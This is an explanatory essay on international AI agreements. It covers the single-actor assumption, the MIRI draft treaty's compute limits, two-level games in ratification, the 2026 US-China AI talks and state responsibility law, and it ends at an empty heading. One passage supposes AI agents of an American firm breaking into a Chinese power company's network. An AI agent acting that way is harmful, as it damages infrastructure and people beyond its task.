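# Divided governments and firms as parties to international AI agreements

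## Why AI agreements treat each party as one actor

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments that states make to one another about developing, trading or using AI. Its parties are those states, or occasionally a body such as the European Union. Some proposed agreements would have states share knowledge or pool computing power, while more demanding ones would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

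Within a government, ministries, legislatures, provinces, armed forces and intelligence services want and know different things. AI developers, the firms and public bodies that train advanced models, are also divided. For example, a board, a safety team and a contractor can disagree over the same training run. Yet proposed AI agreements mostly treat each party as if it decided, knew and acted as one. Scholars of international relations call this the unitary-actor assumption. A plainer name, which also fits firms, is the single-actor assumption.

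AI agreements treat each party as one actor partly because treaties are made between states, even though private companies train most of the leading models. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that bodies like the United Nations are often ill-suited to direct participation by private firms and often vehemently opposed to it. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI. The non-binding resolution asks governments to refrain from using AI where it would unduly endanger human rights, and extends that request to other stakeholders only "where applicable". A separate line encourages companies to obey the laws that already apply to them.

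### Rules, thresholds, declarations, verification

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into the rules that the parties accept, the institutions that enforce those rules and settle disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. In many proposals the central rule is a compute threshold. This is a number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which training a model triggers a rule such as a ban or a duty to ask permission. The threshold is a proxy for danger, used because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer has trained it, while inspectors can count chips and the hours they run.

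A declaration is a party's or firm's formal report of its chips, sites or training runs. Verification is how the other parties check that such reports are true and complete, using methods from satellite images to inspectors in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any process by which member states can assess one another's compliance, and names the two roles the "Prover" and the "Verifier". Both roles belong to states, so the single-actor assumption is built into the vocabulary even before an agreement is drafted.

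### A draft treaty, read for its addressees

Several people and groups have drafted or outlined treaties on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals by the campaign group PauseAI, by Tolga Bilge, and by Miotti and Wasil, each of which would create an international body. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a longer and more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. Their text has fifteen articles with commentary, so readers can check clause by clause who bears each duty.

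The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and are monitored, and smaller runs are unrestricted. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, further training above 10^23 FLOP is banned. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 of them would cross the upper threshold in under three hours. The ban would immediately rule out training runs as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

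The draft requires any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. It also restricts research that would make training much cheaper, spread it over many small sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. An Executive Council runs the arrangement. Its first members are the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body with a Director-General works under it.

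The draft places nearly every duty on "each Party". Under Article I, each party refrains from developing superintelligence and also "prohibits and prevents" its development within its jurisdiction. Article IV obliges it to ban training above the limit and to report large permitted runs before they begin, whoever conducts them. Article V gives it 120 days to find every covered cluster, bring it into a declared facility and file a register, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Under Article VIII, it must prevent prohibited research by any entity in its jurisdiction. Under Article XI, a state that suspects a breach complains to the "Requested Party", which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The article has no procedure for complaining about a ministry or a company. Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence,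 whether a careless laboratory or a determined government is responsible.

Other provisions apply to people and organisations within each party. Under Article VII, the operator of a cluster may have to declare what its chips are doing, and the technical body can have the work rerun to check the declaration. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency, known in arms-control law as a national authority, to keep in touch with researchers and penalise forbidden work. The article also allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Article X protects whistleblowers, expressly including public officials, and voids any contract that would silence them. In their notes to Article VII, Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies and militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and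 the article allows less intrusive inspection methods for such sites.

Two smaller provisions show more clearly that a government may not know about everything that happens under its jurisdiction. Article IV requires a party that "discovers" a training run above the limits to report and halt it, which implies that a run could start without the government's knowledge. Article V makes each party responsible for large clusters without qualification but requires only "reasonable efforts" on the sale and pooling of loose chips, which concedes that some of this activity will go undetected.

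An appendix on locating chips distinguishes clusters that domestic authorities have overlooked from clusters that a state has concealed, and treats concealment as the more serious concern. But once the Council finds a violation, Article XI lists the same measures for both (more monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and a recommendation of forcible action).

### One will, one store of knowledge, full command

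The single-actor assumption consists of three claims. The first is that a party has a single will, so its signature, declarations and conduct all serve the same purpose. The second is that the leadership knows whatever any part of the party knows and can put it in a declaration. The third is that every part of the party does what the leadership orders.

A government can lack will, knowledge or command while having the other two. A president may want to stop an illegal training run and know where it is, but lack command because a court has suspended the order. Another government might be obeyed by everyone but never have counted the chips in its universities, so it makes a false declaration in good faith. A third might know everything and control everyone, but have a leadership split between a faction that wants the treaty and one that wants the weapon. These problems need different remedies.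 Better reporting would help the second government but not the first, which needs a change in its law, or the third, whose problem is political.

Failures of knowledge are the easiest to quantify. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remainder, between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. Epoch AI works from public sources, and a government with access to sales records would do better, so the number of chips that officials cannot trace is probably smaller. Smuggled chips are harder to count because people outside the trade know so little about them. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

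A party that doesn't know what its members are doing often can't control them either. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, which arises when one body (the principal) has to rely on another (the agent) that has different incentives and better information. Suppose a national authority depends on a data-centre operator to declare its training runs. The authority doesn't know what the operator ran, and the operator earns money from runs it leaves out. The authority can audit, fine or reward, but audits cost money and miss things, and a fine deters only if the operator expects to be caught. In a treaty, the problem repeats at every level a declaration passes through before it reaches the treaty body: foreign governments rely on the party's government, that government on its agency, the agency on the firm, and the firm's managers on engineers who understand the work better than they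 do.

### Allison's three models

In a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison gave the classic account of what the single-actor view leaves out. He explained the crisis three times, each time with a different model of how governments act.

The rational-actor model treats a government as a single decision-maker that ranks outcomes and picks the action that best serves its aims. The deterrence argument that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a pure example. They expect rivals to respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage, by cyberattack or even a strike on its data centres, and they expect this prospect to deter states from making such a bid. Their argument treats each state as one actor that sees the danger, weighs it and acts. In *International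 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests a similar approach to treaty design, in which one could "treat the most important nations as rational actors" and work out how much each would value the various features of an exit clause. He doesn't build that model, but reasons through the considerations in words.

The organisational-process model treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations that follow routines. Leaders can start or interrupt a routine, but they seldom control the details. In Allison's best-known example, Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites much as they did at home, with little camouflage, which made the sites easy for American analysts to recognise. Something similar could happen with a country's register of AI chips. The office that compiles it might work from commercial import records, while the defence ministry buys its chips through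 a separate procurement system. The government would then file a register that omits a military cluster, even though nobody had decided to hide it.

The governmental-politics model explains a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with unequal power and different stakes, often a result that none of them would have chosen alone. For example, when a government prepares its position on inspections of military data centres, the foreign ministry might want to accept them, the armed forces might refuse, and the economics ministry might care mainly about a chip-import quota. They might settle on a position that allows inspections at three of the eight sites and includes the quota. A foreign analyst who assumes the government acts as a single actor would look for a strategy behind the choice of three sites, when the number was only a compromise between ministries.

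The single-actor assumption is that each party has a single will, full command of its parts, and knowledge shared across them. All three claims hold in the rational-actor model. In the organisational model, parties lack full command and shared knowledge, and in the political model they lack a single will.

### The case for the simplification

Drafters have decent reasons to keep treating each party as a single actor. A complaint has to be directed to someone who must answer it. Scher and colleagues imagine a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments could blame the other two. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' agreement therefore forbids every kind of contribution to prohibited research, from funding to hosting, so that each state answers for whatever part of the work happens under its jurisdiction. Replies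 would never meet a five-day deadline if blame first had to be divided among the agencies and firms of three countries.

Treating each party as one actor also prevents governments from excusing violations by blaming a rogue ministry. If that excuse worked, every state would have a reason to keep such a ministry. The international law of state responsibility similarly holds states responsible for the conduct of their own organs. Holding the whole party answerable gives its leaders a reason to find out what its parts are doing, which they can usually do more easily than foreigners can.

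Prudence is another reason to treat each party as one actor. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that "attempts to subvert verification regimes are coming from well-resourced state actors". Such a state has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want safeguards that would, for example, make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. This design choice doesn't commit them to the view that states really are single actors. Harack and colleagues similarly assume that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to govern even those uses. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work under milder conditions. By the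 same logic, a camera that a defence ministry cannot fool will also work against a start-up.

That argument mostly works for detecting violations, but a designer who assumes that the government is cheating has to plan without its help. When a firm cheats alone, its own government can use police powers against it. The MIRI draft's comparison of methods for finding chips rates sting operations as very useful to a government searching its own territory for small clusters, but of no use to foreign verifiers. The same comparison rates whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers, because even a carefully compartmentalised state project needs many people and one of them may talk. So one of the better checks on a cheating state depends on the people inside it not all acting together.

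The worst case may not be the most likely one. Scher and Thiergart picture states being involved in the major AI projects of the future. A year later, Scher and his co-authors on the draft treaty wrote that, under current conditions, a private company would probably be the one to build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If so, the most common violation might start in a firm whose government does not know about it or cannot decide what to do.

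Little published work studies AI treaty design and domestic politics together; a study of such a treaty's prospects in China is an exception. The technical literature mostly treats domestic political support as a precondition and does not study it. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", which they define as committed support from key decision-makers, and then turn to the engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for technical feasibility alone and state that "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed". Finke comes closer, because he expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, whether or not the danger has passed, and expects others to spend resources on keeping the limits in place. But he treats these groups as outside pressure on the treaty, and each signatory as a single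 actor. Evidence on divided signatories comes largely by analogy from older treaties on weapons, trade and the environment.

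## Who can commit a divided government

A leader who makes an international agreement on behalf of a state depends mostly on other people to keep it. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this difficulty in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), based on trade talks and economic summits. He describes a leader who negotiates at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other, so the leader needs a single move that works at both.

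Putnam splits the process into two stages. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side decides at home whether to ratify it. In practice the stages overlap, because negotiators consult at home beforehand and drop ideas that would fail there. Putnam uses "ratify" broadly, for any domestic decision an agreement needs to take effect. If a government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if no parliament voted. The one formal limit on ratification is that domestic bodies must accept or reject the text as it stands, because amending it would reopen the talks.

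### A cap that nobody can ratify

A party's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home. Two parties can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two states are negotiating a cap on the size of AI training runs. Party B will accept any cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and Party A's executive will accept any cap from 10^24 to 10^27. A's legislature must also approve the agreement, and its majority accepts only caps from 10^25.5 (about 3.2×10^25) to 10^27. Party A's win-set, the range that both its executive and its legislature accept, is therefore 10^25.5 to 10^27. B accepts nothing in that range, so A's legislature would vote down any cap that B and A's executive agreed on. An analyst who treated the executive as the whole of Party A would wrongly expect a deal, because the executive accepts every cap that B accepts.

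Putnam notes that negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never bring home a text that would fail. Failed ratifications therefore come from misjudging what people at home will accept. This is easy to misjudge for AI because opinions change quickly. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments will keep revising their view of what AI is for and how much it matters while diplomats are still negotiating. Each revision moves the decision up from technical advisers to ministers and heads of government, who have little reason to trust a bargain that others struck with different priorities. He cites the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed in this way.

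A small win-set can also be an advantage. If B relaxes its position and accepts caps up to 10^26, the two win-sets now overlap between 10^25.5 and 10^26. If A's executive could decide alone, B might hold out for 10^24, since the executive would accept that. Because the legislature must also agree, the tightest cap B can get is 10^25.5, about thirty times looser. If A wants a loose cap, its internal division gets it a better deal. But if the legislature insisted on at least 10^26.5, there would be no overlap and no deal.

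American negotiators have often used the need for domestic approval as bargaining leverage. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called such complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". So when a government says that its legislature would never allow foreign inspectors into data centres, the other side has to work out whether that is true.

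### Two ways to break a promise

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver because ratification has failed. In the example, Party A would defect voluntarily if its president secretly let a national laboratory train a model above an agreed cap. It would defect involuntarily if the president signed in good faith but the legislature refused to pass the law that makes the cap binding on firms.

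Involuntary defection, in which a leader makes an agreement but cannot get it approved at home, is common enough to have shaped arms control. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. Putnam's examples come from trade, such as a customs rule that American negotiators agreed to abolish but Congress kept. Threatened penalties work best against a leader who is tempted to cheat. They do much less when a leader wants to comply but loses a vote, unless the legislators also fear the penalties. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, and Putnam points out that a cunning negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as involuntary.

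Divisions at home can also make an agreement possible. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to defeat its domestic opponents. American officials occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end. Similarly, an AI regulator that had failed to win a testing rule at home might welcome a foreign government that insisted on one.

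### Four American routes

The United States can enter an international arrangement in four main ways, which differ in whose approval the president needs and how easily a later president can withdraw.

| Route | Approval needed at home | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate; Congress can override it in domestic law with a later statute |
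| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | A president may try to withdraw, though lawyers dispute whether he can do so alone; the statute behind it stands until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | None beyond the president, who must rely on his own constitutional powers | Any later president can end it; Congress can override it in domestic law |
| Political commitment | None, because it creates no legal obligation | Any later president can drop it at once |

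Seeking Senate consent is the hardest way for a president to enter an agreement, but it doesn't stop a president from withdrawing later. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Congress can try to restrict withdrawal by statute. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

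Congressional-executive agreements have been used for arms control as well as trade. In 1972 both houses approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers by joint resolution, the same year the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Since 1961 a statute has also barred the executive from obliging the United States to limit its "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether a cap on training runs would count as a limit on armaments, and an opponent of an AI agreement would certainly raise the question.

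Presidents have also made important international commitments alone. A sole executive agreement ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981. The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme (the JCPOA) was, for the United States, a political commitment, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018. Leicht considers it both the most workable model for future AI diplomacy and a warning, since "even the JCPOA did not last". The Paris climate agreement shows how quickly presidents can reverse an executive commitment. The United States joined under President Obama in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined under President Biden in 2021, and left again in January 2026.

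The choice of route changes the win-set. If the president of Party A, in the invented example, settles for a political commitment, the legislature gets no vote on the text. Party A's range then widens to between 10^24 and 10^27, and a deal with Party B at 10^25 becomes possible. That deal may last only as long as the president stays in office. A cap on training also has to bind private firms, and a president's signature alone can't make it a crime to train a large model. The president would have to find authority in existing statutes or ask Congress for a new one, which would give the legislature a vote after all. An agreement that comes with a statute is more likely to survive a change of president, because the statute remains law even if the successor dislikes it.

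### Trade officials open the AI talks

Trade negotiators opened the 2026 AI talks between the United States and China. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation to New York on 20 September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, alongside Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short report, mostly about economic matters, with one sentence on AI. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

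Different officials led the two governments' earlier AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. A foreign ministry official led for China, with colleagues from the science ministry and the cyberspace regulator, among others. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. Who negotiates changes what each side can offer. Trade negotiators can exchange an AI concession for a tariff cut, which may make agreement easier, as the package deal did at Bonn. But they don't command armed forces, and a dispute over tariffs or chips can affect the AI talks.

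Later that week President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

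The two governments announced their talks under different names. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers. The Chinese foreign ministry called them a "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Trump later said that Xi liked his term too, but official Chinese accounts kept using "AI". The term "super intelligence" could cause trouble in a legal text, because Scher and colleagues' draft treaty reserves it for systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A duty to report "SI incidents" could therefore cover almost no incidents under the treaty's definition, or almost all AI incidents under the administration's.

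The two sides also differ on what the dialogue is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day that article appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI and stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing it, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

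### Several American voices

The American government has also been divided. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a more hawkish line and Trump has acknowledged both views. In November Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for not blacklisting a company linked to a chip-smuggling investigation.

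On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced AI chips. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese officials who assumed the rule was Commerce's own would have concluded that Lutnick's department had hardened its position. They would have missed that it came partly from the Treasury, whose head, Bessent, was running the AI dialogue with them. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, Bessent said that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. That may well be true, but a foreign government would still want to know whose advice the president was following.

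Congress has had little part in the talks, and its win-set is hard to determine. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One representative is weak evidence of what a chamber of 435 would accept, but her position is a reminder that a legislature can want stricter limits than the executive, the reverse of the invented example.

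### What November produced

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he hoped the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies.

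The main AI result became public the next day in a CNBC interview, where Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. A drone that picks its own target would violate the broad version, but the narrow one might permit it if a person had approved the operation it belonged to.

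The Chinese account of the meeting is even more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI always under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. The broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

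The 2026 understanding between the United States and China is less formal than their earlier commitment. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment in writing. The 2026 understanding covers more military decisions, but outsiders have only Bessent's account of it. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

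The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue they had scheduled in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next session and said preparations were being made through the trade consultation mechanism. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the session as due that month. It is not established whether the session took place or what it produced.

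Neither government has named the offices that will run the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported shortly before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements didn't cover staffing or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He said each country would first need its own rules requiring firms to report incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

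The choice of office matters most in the cases the channel is meant for. Suppose AI agents from an American firm break into a Chinese power company's network. China would want to know whether the American government had ordered the attack. A Treasury official could pass on a denial, but would have to get it from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the firm, and might not know whether they had disclosed everything. A technical office could explain the malfunction faster, but would have less standing to speak for the military. A workable channel probably needs both offices and an agreed procedure for passing alerts between them.

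### The parts of the Chinese side

Many parts of China's government have a stake in AI, and the Communist Party has authority over all of them. Xi leads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He Lifeng is a vice-premier in the State Council, China's cabinet, and his trade team has no authority over the army. The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI at the United Nations and took the lead in Geneva in 2024. Foreign Minister Wang Yi was still active on the subject shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Báo Thanh Hóa's *Trung Quốc* (2026) reports that he urged American visitors to widen cooperation on AI and to turn the two leaders' shared understandings into policy.

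Other bodies handle day-to-day regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of a Party commission, led the drafting of the country's 2023 rules for generative AI and issued them jointly with six other agencies, including the science and industry ministries. These bodies know far more about Chinese models than trade negotiators do. They have no role in the public accounts of the September talks, although their officials may have advised He Lifeng or sat in his delegation.

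Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. A rule that keeps a person in every military decision would slow those decisions. The broader of Bessent's two versions would restrict the army more, and only Xi has the authority to impose it. Liao, who supports clear limits, is interpreting the army's aims as an outside analyst. Nobody has published evidence that Chinese commanders objected to the November understanding, or that anyone consulted them about it.

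Very little is known about how these bodies differ on AI. In public, the commerce ministry presents AI as an item in trade talks and the foreign ministry presents it as a matter for the United Nations, while both condemned the American chip rule of 16 November. The difference in emphasis fits each ministry's ordinary job and may not reflect any disagreement. Chinese officials also rarely quarrel in public the way Bessent's and Lutnick's departments did, so their silence could mean either that they agree or that they keep their disputes inside the Party. An American negotiator who takes the silence for unity is making the single-actor assumption with less evidence than a Chinese negotiator has about Washington.

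### Can a centralised government commit more easily?

A common objection is that two-level games are a problem only for democracies. On this view, China's leader can decide alone, so the country's partners need to persuade only him.

The reply is partly right, because China's legislature formally ratifies important treaties but does not defy the Party leadership. A text that Xi supports is therefore very unlikely to fail there, and the risk of involuntary defection at that stage is much lower than in the US Senate. Xi also faces no term limit, whereas a promise that rests only on Trump's word may expire when he leaves office in January 2029. Having the same leader throughout is some advantage in a partner to an agreement that has to last a decade.

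But a formal vote is only one kind of ratification in Putnam's sense. He cites Japan in 1930, where officials read the constitution as giving the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. Armed forces, provinces and state laboratories can also obstruct an agreement without voting on it, by reporting late or quietly continuing the work it restricts. The central leadership may find out long after it has promised compliance. Even a leadership that needs no vote depends on its subordinates to report accurately and obey.

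A leader who can commit without anyone's approval can also withdraw without it. If Xi decided that a compute cap no longer suited China, no court or hostile legislature would slow him down. American presidents have also left treaties on their own authority. American commitments are more secure mainly when Congress attaches statutes to an agreement, because a president can't repeal them. The China talks have produced no such statute.

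Foreign governments can also see much more of American politics than of Chinese politics. They can estimate Senate votes, read court rulings and follow public disagreements between cabinet members. This gives them some idea of the American win-set before they negotiate, and some means of judging later whether a broken promise was voluntary. Governments negotiating with China have much less of this information, so although they may get a signature sooner, they may know less about whether China will keep the agreement.

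The arrangements of 2026 don't show who can commit either government, because they have required little of anyone. Both governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about undefined incidents and, by one side's account, to keep people involved in military decisions. No firm has had to stop a training run or army to admit an inspector. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A promise would really test either government's power to commit if it required one of that government's own ministries or firms to give up something it wanted to keep.

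## When an act counts as the state's own

If someone breaks the rules of an AI agreement on the territory of a state that has joined it, whether the state itself has broken its promise depends on legal attribution, the rule by which an act counts in law as the act of a state. Factual attribution is the separate task of finding out who inside the party ordered the act, knew of it or carried it out. A state can be legally responsible for an act even if its leaders knew nothing about it. Nor does the law always hold a state responsible for an act that half its cabinet privately welcomed.

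The main statement of the rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If an army laboratory trains a model, the training is an act of the state, but it is unlawful only if some rule forbade it.

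The Commission observes in its commentary that the law could in theory hold a state responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. International law does not go that far, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A private person's act therefore counts as the state's only if it meets one of the tests in the articles.

### Officials who disobey

Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state. An organ can be a legislature, a court, a ministry or a village policeman, and it can belong to a province or to the central government. After the Second World War, a commission held Italy responsible for a decree of the Sicilian regional government, despite Sicily's autonomy under Italian law. A French-Mexican commission had gone further in 1929, holding that a federal state is responsible for the acts of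 its member states even if its constitution gives the central government no power to control them.

The Commission's commentary explains that a state can't escape responsibility "by a mere process of internal subdivision", though domestic law may still treat the parts separately. In a dispute over a water concession in the Argentine province of Tucumán, an arbitration committee decided in 2002 that Argentina was responsible for the province's acts under an investment treaty, but that Tucumán alone was responsible for its own contracts.

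Article 5 extends the rule to bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by domestic law to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that guards prisoners. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it makes an arrest, but not when it sells a ticket. Under an AI agreement, a private auditor with legal power to approve training runs would probably fall under Article 5 when it grants an approval. A developer that trains a commercial model would not, even if the government owned some of its shares.

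Under Article 7, if an organ or an Article 5 body acts in its official capacity, its conduct is the state's even when it exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. The French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means it gave them. The rule does not cover purely private acts, such as an off-duty soldier robbing a neighbour.

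Article 7 is partly a response to a problem of evidence. In 1898 the Spanish government argued that a narrower rule would encourage abuse, since foreigners would seldom have any practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The law therefore makes the state responsible either way, even if the government doesn't fully control its officials, so the injured state doesn't have to reconstruct a chain of command that it can't see.

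### Private developers and effective control

Most frontier developers are private companies, so Article 8 matters more for them. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's own if that person was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that broke the rule.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the standard for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contras, a rebel force. The Court found that the United States had financed, organised and equipped the contras, and had helped to choose targets and plan operations. It held the United States responsible for that support, but refused to attribute the contras' own violations of the laws of war to the United States without proof that it had "effective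 control" of the operations in which they occurred. The contras' heavy dependence on American money was not enough, because they could have committed those acts without American direction.

In the Tadić case of 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, which was whether the state had "overall control" of an armed group. This meant helping to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for them. The tribunal was deciding whether a conflict was international. When the ICJ returned to the issue in 2007, it kept the effective control test for state responsibility. The looser test also dealt with organised armed groups, so it would be hard to apply to a software company.

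Suppose that a government pays half the cost of a developer's data centre, buys most of its services and has an official on its board. The developer then trains a model above the agreed compute threshold. None of those ties shows that the government directed the run. An accusing state would need something like a contract that specified the run, or messages in which officials told the engineers to proceed. The firm and the suspected government would hold those documents.

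State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's own. When Iran's national oil company seized property, a tribunal hearing American claims against Iran declined to attribute the seizure to the state, because nobody had proved that Iran had used its ownership to order it. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran where evidence showed that Iran had used its control of the company to get a particular result.

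The effective-control test gives a dishonest government a reason to offer generous support and avoid written orders. Under a looser test, however, a government that places safety inspectors inside a developer, or requires official approval for its largest training runs, would look more like the developer's controller than a government that leaves it alone. A state might then supervise its developers less to limit its own liability.

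Article 11 covers conduct that a state later accepts as its own, which takes more than praise. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure became Iran's act only once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A government that found an illegally trained model and locked it away would probably not meet this test. If it moved the model to a defence ministry and used it, the case that it had adopted the conduct would be much stronger.

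### Answering for the failure to prevent

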